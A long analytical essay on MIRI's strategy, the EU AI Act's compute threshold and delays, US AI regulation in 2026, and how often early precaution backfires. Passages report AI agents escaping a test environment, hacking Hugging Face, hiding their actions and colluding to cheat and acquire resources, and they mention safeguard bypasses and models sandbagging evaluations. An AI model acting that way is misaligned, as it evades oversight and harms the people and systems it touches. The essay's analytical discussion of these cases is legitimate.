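On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but Yudkowsky's pessimism was real. After ChatGPT made the public more willing to listen, MIRI turned towards governments and the press. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI put an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI first among its objectives, and in its communications strategy it stated its aim as "Shut it Down".

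MIRI's technical research shrank. Some commenters on its June 2024 newsletter worried about how Garrabrant and his colleagues would earn a living. One asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would not fund the research a pause is supposed to allow. MIRI (2025) says it still supports a small amount of alignment research in-house.

In 2026 MIRI still wants a worldwide halt. Its *Announcing* (2026) describes an article calling on the United States to lead the halt, six new papers on technical governance, and a daily AI news service. MIRI's governance researchers had compared four possible futures and found that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe.

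Soares, now MIRI's president, thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares has stopped saving for retirement, much as Ellsberg refused RAND's pension during the missile gap. Soares can also imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if those centres had a real chance of producing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Such strikes could backfire by leading governments to hide the work, as the Osirak raid may have done.

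### Whether the agenda did harm

Mathematics that AI developers don't use can't directly make AI more dangerous. So if MIRI's agenda made outcomes worse, it did so by displacing other work or by influencing other people.

The agenda used money and talent. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, or roughly $35 million to $44 million in total. That is about a third of what Anthropic raised in its first funding round, but safety research was a small field, and *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* called MIRI the largest group devoted purely to existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. Open Philanthropy alone gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020.

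This increased the danger only if the people and money would otherwise have gone to more useful safety work. That seems unlikely for many of the early researchers. Soares described them as an unusual kind of mathematician, and few other organisations were paying anyone to work on AI safety in 2014. The case is stronger after 2017, when MIRI began recruiting software engineers who could have studied neural networks instead. But there is little evidence about what those engineers would have done, and some would probably have taken ordinary programming jobs.

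Some of MIRI's research was also about the kind of AI that companies were building. In 2020 one of its researchers, Evan Hubinger, compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI and mentored another researcher who was studying whether gradient descent could produce a deceptive AI.

The evidence that MIRI put other researchers off AI safety is mostly anecdotal. Soares admitted that most people in the field "look at us kind of funny" when MIRI's staff got excited about logical induction. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, said that its efforts would have seemed "mostly inane" without the idea of deconfusion. A machine-learning researcher who met AI safety this way might well have decided that it had nothing to do with real systems. Yet the field grew quickly during these years. Soares thinks that clearer concepts helped, because scientists began to take the danger seriously only once the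 people warning about it had stopped talking nonsense. A commenter on *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* had also begun to find claims about AI more plausible, and gave MIRI some of the credit.

MIRI's secrecy had a clearer downside. Soares did not know whether the 2017 project had failed because the theory was wrong, because the problem was too hard or because his team had carried it out badly. Outsiders couldn't help him find out, since MIRI had published few of the details. They also learned very little that could save them from repeating the failure. The secrecy was meant to prevent the kind of harm that critics later blamed on RLHF, and it may have been a sensible precaution. But it looks less valuable now, since the research produced nothing that its leaders thought worth pursuing as their main work.

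It is harder to judge whether MIRI left behind a misleading picture of AI, but its influence has lasted. In *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, the AI company Mechanize replies to its critics. It calls Yudkowsky the central figure among people who worry about AI, and treats his 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as the closest thing they have to a standard argument. Mechanize has an interest in proving that argument wrong.

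Language models learn a great deal about human values from text, and critics can point out that people once expected to have to spell those values out for a machine. But the 2014 agenda already proposed building agents that learn what to value, because MIRI's researchers thought nobody could specify it precisely. Their main worry also still applies, since an AI can understand what people want without being motivated to do it.

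A more damaging mistake may have been about who could stop AI. If a few programmers could build it on ordinary computers, governments had little hope of preventing them, and a safety group's best chance was to solve the problem first. Modern AI needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, which governments can count and control. In 2026 Soares told an interviewer that with unlimited money he would buy the chip supply chain. MIRI might have started working on such controls years earlier if it had expected AI to need so much hardware. But in 2018 Soares was also leaving outreach to others because most people worried about AI were already doing it, and few politicians would probably have listened before ChatGPT.

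On this evidence, the agenda was mostly wasted effort, but the case that it made outcomes worse is weak. It was also a more reasonable bet than its results suggest. Even a small chance of success could justify it, because mathematics that goes unused does little harm. The 2017 project was a worse bet because it needed both a scientific breakthrough and companies willing to adopt it.

### What lasted

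The agenda's defenders can say that it was never meant to produce tools for 2026. Logical induction is still a correct answer to a question that had no good answer before, although it has not made any trained model safer. The problem of trusting a successor has also become more practical, because AI companies now use their models to help develop the next ones and need some reason to trust the result. Löb's theorem doesn't stop language models from building new models, since they don't choose their actions by proving theorems.

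Some early theory also described behaviour that people later observed. MIRI's researchers and others argued that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and avoid interference, since both make most goals easier to reach. Gioino reports that in July 2026 about 700 AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and in many cases tried to hide what they had done. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in a post on the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe groups of agents that summer working together to cheat on tasks and get resources and internet access.

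This fits the prediction well, though one company's accident can't show that most advanced AI would behave the same way. The agents might have been imitating behaviour they had read about, or following habits that training had rewarded, without any lasting goals of their own. The incident also supports MIRI's warning much more than its agenda, because predicting that an AI might seize resources didn't require the mathematics of successors or logical induction.

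### Ord on when to do specific research

The philosopher Toby Ord anticipated much of this in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, published in July 2014. He compares looking into the future to being nearsighted. Someone who spends ten years making a certain kind of AI safer may find that another kind mattered more, that ordinary researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that policy was more important than research. The same work is less likely to be misdirected if it is done later, when the danger is easier to see.

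Other work is worth more when done early. Changing direction helps most before a field has gone far the wrong way. Training people and improving organisations bring benefits for years. Recruiting supporters can help even more, because some will recruit others and all can move to whichever problem turns out to matter. Ord guesses that an early hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred extra hours of work later. He also thinks it plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while early work on growth or direction has ten times as much.

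Ord makes an exception for research that has to happen in sequence. Suppose a problem needs four discoveries, each depending on the one before and each taking five years. Adding researchers could not shorten the work to less than 20 years, so it would have to start at least 20 years before the solution was needed. Ord was less certain of this consideration than of his others, and the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most. Soares later defended MIRI's work in this way, arguing that people can clear up some confusions only after they have cleared up others.

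By Ord's standard, MIRI's best early work may have been its least technical. It ran workshops and an annual conference, and Yudkowsky's writing led to the forum LessWrong, where many people who now work on AI safety first learned about it. Field-building has its own risks, however, and MIRI's conference played a part in DeepMind getting funded. Ord also accepted that some early research could help a field grow by making it academically respectable, and MIRI's mathematics may have helped a little in this way.

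But his schedule depended on a forecast. He cited a survey of experts whose median estimate gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading AI researchers. He therefore recommended more work on growth and direction over the following decade, and more of the specific research in later decades. Anyone who followed this strictly would have left most technical work until about 2024, when ChatGPT was two years old and companies were racing to improve on it.

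The 2017 research on RLHF was also early and specific, but it suited the kind of AI that was later built. Christiano and his colleagues worked with existing neural networks, so they could find out within months whether their method worked, and other researchers could try it on larger networks as those appeared. MIRI had no comparable test for its 2017 project, and Soares wrote at the time that its progress had to be judged mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

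## AI laws written before the technology settled

Researchers who guess wrong about the future of AI can change their plans, as MIRI did. Lawmakers find this harder, because companies and regulators spend years preparing for a law, and amending it takes another round of negotiation. The European Union drafted its AI Act before ChatGPT existed, rewrote part of it before passing it, and later postponed much of it. The drafters were right that AI could hurt people, but they expected most of the harm to come from systems built for a particular purpose.

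Critics say that the act targeted the wrong kind of AI, that it cost companies money without protecting anyone, and that laws like it provoked a backlash against any AI regulation. Each of these claims could be true even if the others are false.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with controlling new technology. Early on, people can still change it easily but don't know enough about the harm it will do. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Around 1900, for example, a city could have planned its streets to limit cars, but nobody knew how much smog and sprawl cars would cause. By 1960 people knew, but millions of them lived in places they could reach only by car.

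More research at the start can't fully solve this. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that new technologies keep changing and that many of their effects appear only once people use them on a large scale.

Collingridge advised governments to make decisions that are easy to correct, rather than to wait. Examples include keeping several technical options open and preventing any one of them from becoming too entrenched to change. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars often cite the dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of his argument.

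### How the EU rewrote its act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and put strict requirements on "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. The main requirement for chatbots was to tell people they were talking to a machine.

Large language models don't fit this scheme well, because the same model can write a poem, rank job applicants and help a hacker. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the Parliament and the member states were still working on the bill. In the 2023 negotiations they added a chapter on general-purpose models, and the act became law in the summer of 2024. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), all developers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright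 policy and publish a summary of the training material, and developers of the most advanced models must also address dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control.

The act was supposed to start in stages, but in 2026 the EU changed several of the dates.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on uses such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
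| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Power to fine those developers | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent | None | December 2026 |

The rules in the EU's AI Act that were written hurriedly after ChatGPT's release took effect on time, but the high-risk rules, planned since 2021, were late. The delay had more to do with missing technical standards than with changes in AI. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it is complying with the act. Without standards, a company selling hiring software would have had to guess how much testing was enough. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline by its research service,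 records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, two months after the high-risk rules were originally due to start.

In November 2025, the Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing the high-risk rules until standards and guidance were ready, with December 2027 or August 2028 as the latest start dates. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, made those dates fixed. Members of the Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The EU published the final text on 24 July, nine days before the high-risk rules would have started, although the deal negotiators reached in May had given companies a little earlier warning.

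### What the computing threshold measures

The negotiators needed a way to identify the most advanced models, and they chose the amount of computation used in training. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, or ten million billion billion basic calculations. A common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

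A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. With 15 trillion tokens, models with 400 billion and 70 billion parameters need

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

The larger model is well over the threshold and the smaller one is under it. With this much text, a model crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The developer of the smaller model could train it on 23 trillion tokens and stay just below the threshold, though the extra training would probably make the model more capable.

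Computation is a poor guide to a model's ability when that ability comes from later training. Raters preferred the small InstructGPT to a far larger model because of its tuning. The act counts a developer's tuning before release, but an operation spent on tuning can add far more ability than one spent on predicting web pages. Other people can also change a model after its release. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* reports that removing a model's safeguards can cost as little as $200, and that connecting a model to extra tools has brought out dangerous abilities such as hacking.

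The threshold also doesn't account for how long a model reasons when someone uses it. A 70-billion-parameter model performs roughly 1.4 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it performs about a hundred times as many. It may then solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong, but its training total is still 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

Still, the threshold has practical advantages. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, and the model can't distort that figure by deliberately doing badly, as it might on a test. The threshold is crude, but it is one of the easier parts of the act to correct, because the Commission can move it without a new law and can also add a dangerous model that falls below it.

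### Whether the act missed its target

If the EU had passed the 2021 draft of its AI Act unchanged, a company could have released a model that was very good at writing computer viruses while facing few duties under the act, as long as nobody sold the model for a high-risk use.

The final act does cover such a model. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run evaluations and request access to the most advanced models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

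Starting early may have helped. When ChatGPT appeared, the EU already had a bill and officials who had spent years on the subject, so it could add a chapter in about a year. The US Congress had no bill at a similar stage and has not passed a comparable law since. The EU's original high-risk rules are also still relevant, because software that unfairly rejects job applicants does the same harm whether or not it contains a language model.

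The act has less control over what happens inside a company before it releases a model. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an evaluation. The Centre for Future Generations argues that governments should intervene before companies develop dangerous models, partly because somebody could steal a model that its developer had decided not to release. If that's right, the EU's law, though written early, still intervenes too late in the process.

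### Costs before benefits

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the AI Act's dates, acknowledges that late standards and slow national governments made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from AEI, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues more broadly that European technology rules have delayed products and discouraged investment. But that claim covers all European technology regulation, including privacy and competition laws that are older than the AI Act.

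The high-risk rules have not taken effect, so they can't have prevented much harm yet. Companies spent money preparing for August 2026, but nobody has been protected as a result. Most of that effort has been wasted so far, though some of the preparation will still be useful in 2027. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the postponement allowed more time but didn't fix the real fault, which is that the act demands too much of high-risk systems.

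One provision could make outcomes worse by discouraging companies from fixing flawed systems. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules start, it can generally keep selling that system without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Suppose a company's hiring software marks down people who have taken time off to care for children. The company can avoid the new rules by leaving the software alone, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. If it rebuilds the software to remove the bias, it may have to comply with all of them. The postponement gives companies 16 more months to release systems under this exemption. Nobody has shown that companies are using the delay this way, but a rush of launches in late 2027 would suggest that they are.

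It is also too early to judge the rules on general-purpose models. The AI Office has had enforcement powers for four months, and Stan reports that its evaluation unit has only 36 people. The high-risk rules will be easier to test, because some companies sell the same hiring software in Europe and the United States. If that software wrongly rejects European applicants as often as American ones in 2029, the critics will have a strong case.

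### Backlash in the United States

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in May 2024. Like the EU's 2021 draft, it regulated uses of AI. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They couldn't agree on how to do so, and in August 2025 they postponed it to the end of June 2026.

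California's legislators tried to regulate the most powerful models instead. Their bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take precautions against catastrophes and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued those that didn't comply. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that smaller models could be just as dangerous. He then asked experts for advice, and a year later he signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns, but it has no shutdown requirement.

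Meanwhile, Republicans in Washington were trying to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. That December, President Trump signed an executive order in which he criticised Colorado's law in particular and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

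California is evidence against the idea that an ambitious early bill makes later regulation harder. Legislators seem to have learned from the fight over SB 1047 what developers and the governor would accept, and Anthropic endorsed the bill's successor. But Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so no company ever had to comply with it, and companies had less reason to resent it.

Colorado fits the backlash theory better. Its legislators passed a law and then struggled to make it workable, which gave opponents of state regulation a convenient example. But states were considering hundreds of AI bills in 2025, and companies that sell the same product everywhere would have wanted a single national rule even without Colorado's law. The law probably made pre-emption easier to argue for, but there is little evidence that it caused the push.

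In Europe, complaints about the AI Act led lawmakers to postpone its high-risk rules, but they continued to regulate AI. The 2026 law that delayed those rules also banned tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The United States is an example of a government acting without a law. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that taking part was optional on paper, and that the order said it did not create a licensing requirement. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have made the scheme compulsory unless a new or existing law allowed it.

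Ten days later the Commerce Department used existing export controls to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company disabled both models for all its customers to be sure of complying. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government had not demanded a general shutdown.

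Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

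The government may have been right about the danger, but restricting access by nationality was a poor way to contain it, because a trick for getting around safeguards works as well for an American criminal. The shutdown also frustrated customers across the cybersecurity industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), when such models were starting to change how companies find and fix flaws. Nobody has shown that the order prevented an attack, or that losing the models for two and a half weeks allowed one.

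The administration intervened again after the order. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection to making this "the long-term default". The same day, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published *What Should Be Done* (2026), whose author had predicted that the voluntary programme would in practice be compulsory licensing and now considered that prediction correct. The administration completed its framework for such reviews in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, so developers can't plan around its rules.

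An administration that opposed AI regulation therefore ended up regulating AI case by case. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", and notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Leaders of several labs have since asked for binding rules. But even under such a law, the Commerce Department could have issued the June order unless Congress had also limited the use of export controls on AI models.

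### Whether an amendable law would have done better

A law that fits Collingridge's advice would start with duties that are useful whatever form AI takes. Governments need to know about serious accidents whether the system is a chatbot or a robot, and early reports would help them decide what to regulate next. California's SB 53 comes fairly close. It requires incident reports, lets developers write their own safety plans, and directs a state agency to recommend updates every year as the technology changes. It is also cheap to comply with, so the state would lose little if the law turned out to be aimed at the wrong problem. However, a developer can comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

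The Commission can change the EU act's computing threshold by itself, but changing the dates for the high-risk rules took the EU's institutions from November 2025 to July 2026. The EU would have avoided some of that trouble if the original act had started those rules only when standards were ready, as the Commission later proposed. But companies that help write the standards would then have had a reason to work slowly, which is why the proposal needed final deadlines.

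An amendable law would probably have served Europe better for the high-risk rules, where the main problem was a fixed date that nobody was ready for. The benefit is less clear for the most powerful models. If one of them could cause a catastrophe within a year or two, reporting incidents and adjusting the rules afterwards might be too slow. Amendments can also make a law worse, because companies that the rules could hurt will lobby at every revision.

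Holden Karnofsky raises a more basic objection in the interview excerpted in *Quotes*. People who are unsure what a government should do about AI often want to give it new powers so that it can act later. He says this is "not a neutral intervention", because nobody knows who will be in power when those powers are used, or what they will want. The James Madison Institute warns that if a lab can't earn money from a model until the White House approves it, an administration could demand favours in return for approval, including control over what the model says.

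The June order makes this worry more concrete. The administration had been in a long dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models, so some observers suspected that the order was a punishment. There is no public proof of that, but the government never published reasons that outsiders could check. Officials used an old law that Congress had not written with chatbots in mind, so a government can have power over AI even if it declines to pass a new law. A new law can restrict officials as well as empower them, for instance by requiring written reasons and a quick appeal to a court.

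How much these powers are worth depends on how likely people think an AI catastrophe is. In the same collection of interviews, Robert Wiblin notes that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a licensing law would cut that chance by a tenth but add a 1% chance that a government uses its control of AI to seize lasting power, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who starts at 1 in 2 would expect the law to remove five percentage points of risk and add one. Someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 would expect it to remove only a hundredth of a point, and so to add about a hundred times as much risk as it removes.

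## How often early action backfires, and cases where it worked

The eight cases are all suspected failures, so they can't show how often early action backfires or why. Suppose people act early on 100 warnings, and 20 of the actions backfire. A historian who studies only those 20 finds that 16 were hasty, so haste looks dangerous. But if 64 of the 80 successful actions were also hasty, then 16 of the 80 hasty actions backfired, as did 4 of the 20 careful ones. Both rates are one in five, so haste made no difference, but the historian would have to study the successes to find that out.

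Nobody has assembled an unbiased sample of early warnings. The closest substitutes come from environmental regulation and medicine, and neither is very close.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner tested a common complaint, that cautious governments keep regulating dangers that don't exist. They searched the literature and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that someone had called needless regulation. They then checked each case against current science, using reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization first, then national reviews, and journal articles if there were no reviews.

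| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The science is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only one of several dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were food irradiation, swine flu and southern corn leaf blight. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture expected the blight to ruin much of the harvest and decided on extra planting. The blight returned but did far less damage than the year before, probably because the weather had changed.

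Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare compared with real dangers that governments ignored. Their count of four false alarms in 88 cases is weak support for this, because the cases came from critics' complaints rather than a sample of regulations. Their examples of ignored dangers came mainly from an earlier volume in the same series, which contained only such examples. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones, which is modest evidence that such examples are hard to find.

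The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) argued in *Regulatory False Positives* that a risk could count as "real" under the criteria in an earlier version of the study even when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, regulators often assume the worst plausible exposure to a chemical to be safe, and the study treated some of those assumptions as measurements. It also treated some ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. Cox argued that such criteria could explain why the study found so few false alarms.

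If Cox is right, some of the 28 cases counted as real dangers are unsettled. That would leave the number of proven false alarms at four but raise the number of possible ones above 32. Four is best read as a minimum, because proving that something is harmless is very hard. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

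Hansen and Tickner's count also doesn't measure how often early action made outcomes worse. The advice to avoid peanuts and the campaign against arsenic would not qualify as false alarms under their definition, because the dangers were real. Their list includes the insecticide DDT, and some critics say government restrictions on it led to more deaths from malaria. Hansen and Tickner classify DDT as a real danger, which may be correct, but that doesn't settle whether the restrictions increased deaths.

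Early action is more likely to make outcomes worse in the six cases where reducing one risk could increase another, but even there regulators sometimes avoided this. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham, can form chemicals that cause cancer. Nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, so a ban could have killed people. American regulators instead required less nitrite and the addition of vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell by four-fifths, with no loss of protection against botulism.

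In a separate study of such cases, *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2008) found that only a few were genuine trade-offs. In many of the others, a safer alternative was available when regulators made their decision. This is encouraging for future regulators, but the earlier decisions may still have done harm. In Bangladesh, deep wells were a safer alternative, but most families who gave up a contaminated well didn't get a deep one.

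### The 1976 swine flu programme

Of the four false alarms, only swine flu led to a response that killed people. In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. On 4 February Private David Lewis left his sickbed for a five-mile night march, collapsed and died. The Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, found that Lewis and several other recruits had a swine flu virus similar to the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19.

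Blood tests showed that the virus had spread from person to person and infected more than 200 recruits. Investigators didn't find it in the surrounding towns. But Americans under 50 had no antibodies to it, and as far as experts knew, a new strain of flu had never appeared without causing a major epidemic.

Finding the virus in February also gave officials time to make a vaccine before the next flu season, which they had lacked in earlier pandemics. They had to move quickly because manufacturers, who grew flu vaccine in fertilised eggs, had just finished that year's supply and usually slaughtered their roosters at that point. After the slaughter, manufacturers couldn't resume production for several months.

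On 13 March David Sencer, the CDC's director, recommended buying enough vaccine for the whole population and helping the states give it. Eleven days later President Gerald Ford announced the campaign on television and asked Congress for $135 million. One of the CDC's outside advisers had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the danger was clearer. In May Albert Sabin, who developed the oral polio vaccine and had at first supported the campaign, publicly suggested the same thing.

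The case for alarm weakened over the next few months. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed symptoms, all minor. CDC staff investigated reports of swine flu in Manila and Taiwan and found them wrong. Meanwhile, the manufacturers' insurers refused to cover the vaccine, and the manufacturers wouldn't release it until Congress made the government responsible for claims.

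Vaccinations began on 1 October, and more than 40 million people were vaccinated within ten weeks. In November doctors in Minnesota began to report vaccinated patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. By mid-December the CDC knew of 107 cases nationwide, including six deaths. The syndrome affected between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. At those rates, 40 million vaccinations would have led to 200 to 400 cases, most of which would not otherwise have occurred. Officials suspended the campaign on 16 December, and the pandemic did not occur.

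The swine flu programme responded to a false alarm and made outcomes slightly worse, because it hurt people whom the virus would never have reached. It may also have done indirect harm. That December, a CDC official said measles was increasing and blamed the campaign for diverting resources.

### Making the vaccine and using it

The next health secretary asked Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, to find out what had gone wrong. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) gives a detailed chronology, and its chapter *Reflections* identifies the central mistake as combining the decision to manufacture the vaccine with the decision to vaccinate everyone. Sencer had asked in his memo for both to be made within two weeks, but only manufacturing had to start that soon, and the decision to vaccinate everyone could have waited for months.

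Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have set a trigger in advance, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. The government would have drawn up plans, made the vaccine and distributed both, but started injections only if the trigger occurred. One adviser, Russell Alexander, had in effect asked Sencer what evidence would make officials change course, and Neustadt and Fineberg think the answer should have been part of the original decision.

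Officials also refused to estimate the chance of a pandemic, because they thought doing so would be unscientific. Reuel Stallones, an epidemiologist whom Ford had consulted, explained their reasoning to Neustadt and Fineberg with a table of four outcomes, since there could be a pandemic or not and the government could vaccinate or not. In the table, people suffered avoidable harm only if there was a pandemic and no vaccination programme. It omitted the possibility that the vaccine would hurt people when there was no pandemic. In terms of the earlier formula, officials treated c, the harm a remedy does when the danger is absent, as zero. The committees that advised against peanuts had made a similar assumption.

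Sencer later defended the programme in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), written with Donald Millar, who had run it. They argue that when people could die, doing too much is better than doing too little. They had feared that if they waited for the virus to spread, no vaccination campaign could keep up with it. In the 1957 pandemic, doctors had given only about a quarter of the vaccine before massive outbreaks began. They also point out that if swine flu had arrived, its danger would have been far greater than the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome. But they accept that starting vaccinations because of the Fort Dix outbreak deserves "serious question and debate".

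A rough calculation gives their argument some support. The 1968 pandemic, which was milder than the one in 1957, killed about 33,000 Americans. Suppose a swine flu pandemic had been as deadly and early vaccination had prevented a third of the deaths, or 11,000. Vaccinating all 200 million Americans would have caused about 2,000 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome at the higher of the two rates, and about 110 deaths if the early reports were typical. On these assumptions, vaccination would have saved lives on average if the chance of a pandemic was above 1%.

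Storing the vaccine was a stronger alternative to immediate vaccination than doing nothing. Sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have vaccinated people within two months of a second outbreak. Assuming a delayed campaign would still have prevented 5,500 deaths, vaccinating immediately was better only if the chance of a pandemic was above about 2%. The benefits in both calculations are guesses, and neither includes people who were paralysed but survived, or the damage to trust in vaccines.

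Making the vaccine was a good decision given what officials knew, although it turned out badly. Injecting it in October was harder to justify, because more than seven months had passed without a second outbreak. It was still reasonable, since the 1918 virus had also seemed to fade after its first outbreaks in the spring and then spread widely in late summer. Committing the country to mass vaccination in March was the clearer mistake, because officials could have waited six months for better evidence without delaying any injections.

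### Established treatments that failed their tests

Medicine offers something closer to a rate, because researchers sometimes run trials of treatments that doctors already use. In *A decade of reversal* (2013), Prasad, Vandross and colleagues read every original article that one leading journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) found it no better than a lesser or older alternative, a result the researchers call a reversal. Another 138 (38%) confirmed that the practice worked, and the rest were inconclusive.

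In a larger review, *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) found a lower rate, with 396 reversals among 1,644 randomised trials of established practices (24%). They were stricter than the earlier team in one respect, because they dropped any reversal that a later review of the evidence contradicted.

Even 24% is probably too high for medicine as a whole. Researchers are more likely to test a treatment that they already doubt, and nobody is going to run a trial to find out whether setting broken legs works. Leading journals may also prefer to publish surprising results.

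A reversal is also different from a sign error, because a treatment that is no better than its alternative may be useless rather than harmful. For instance, a trial didn't show that nicotine patches significantly helped pregnant women stop smoking, or that the patches harmed them. In one of the more serious reversals, 7.5% of patients whose hearts had stopped outside hospital recovered with good brain function after chest compressions by hand, compared with 3.1% of those treated with an automatic device.

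Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe 20 reversals in detail. In at least seven, the established practice left patients worse off in some respect. If the same proportion held for all 396 reversals, about 8% of the established practices in these trials did some measurable harm. This figure is very rough because the researchers chose the 20 for variety and some of the harms were minor. It also covers ordinary treatments, not just responses to new warnings. Still, it suggests that sign errors are common enough to look for, even in a profession that tests its work more than most.

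### The Montreal Protocol

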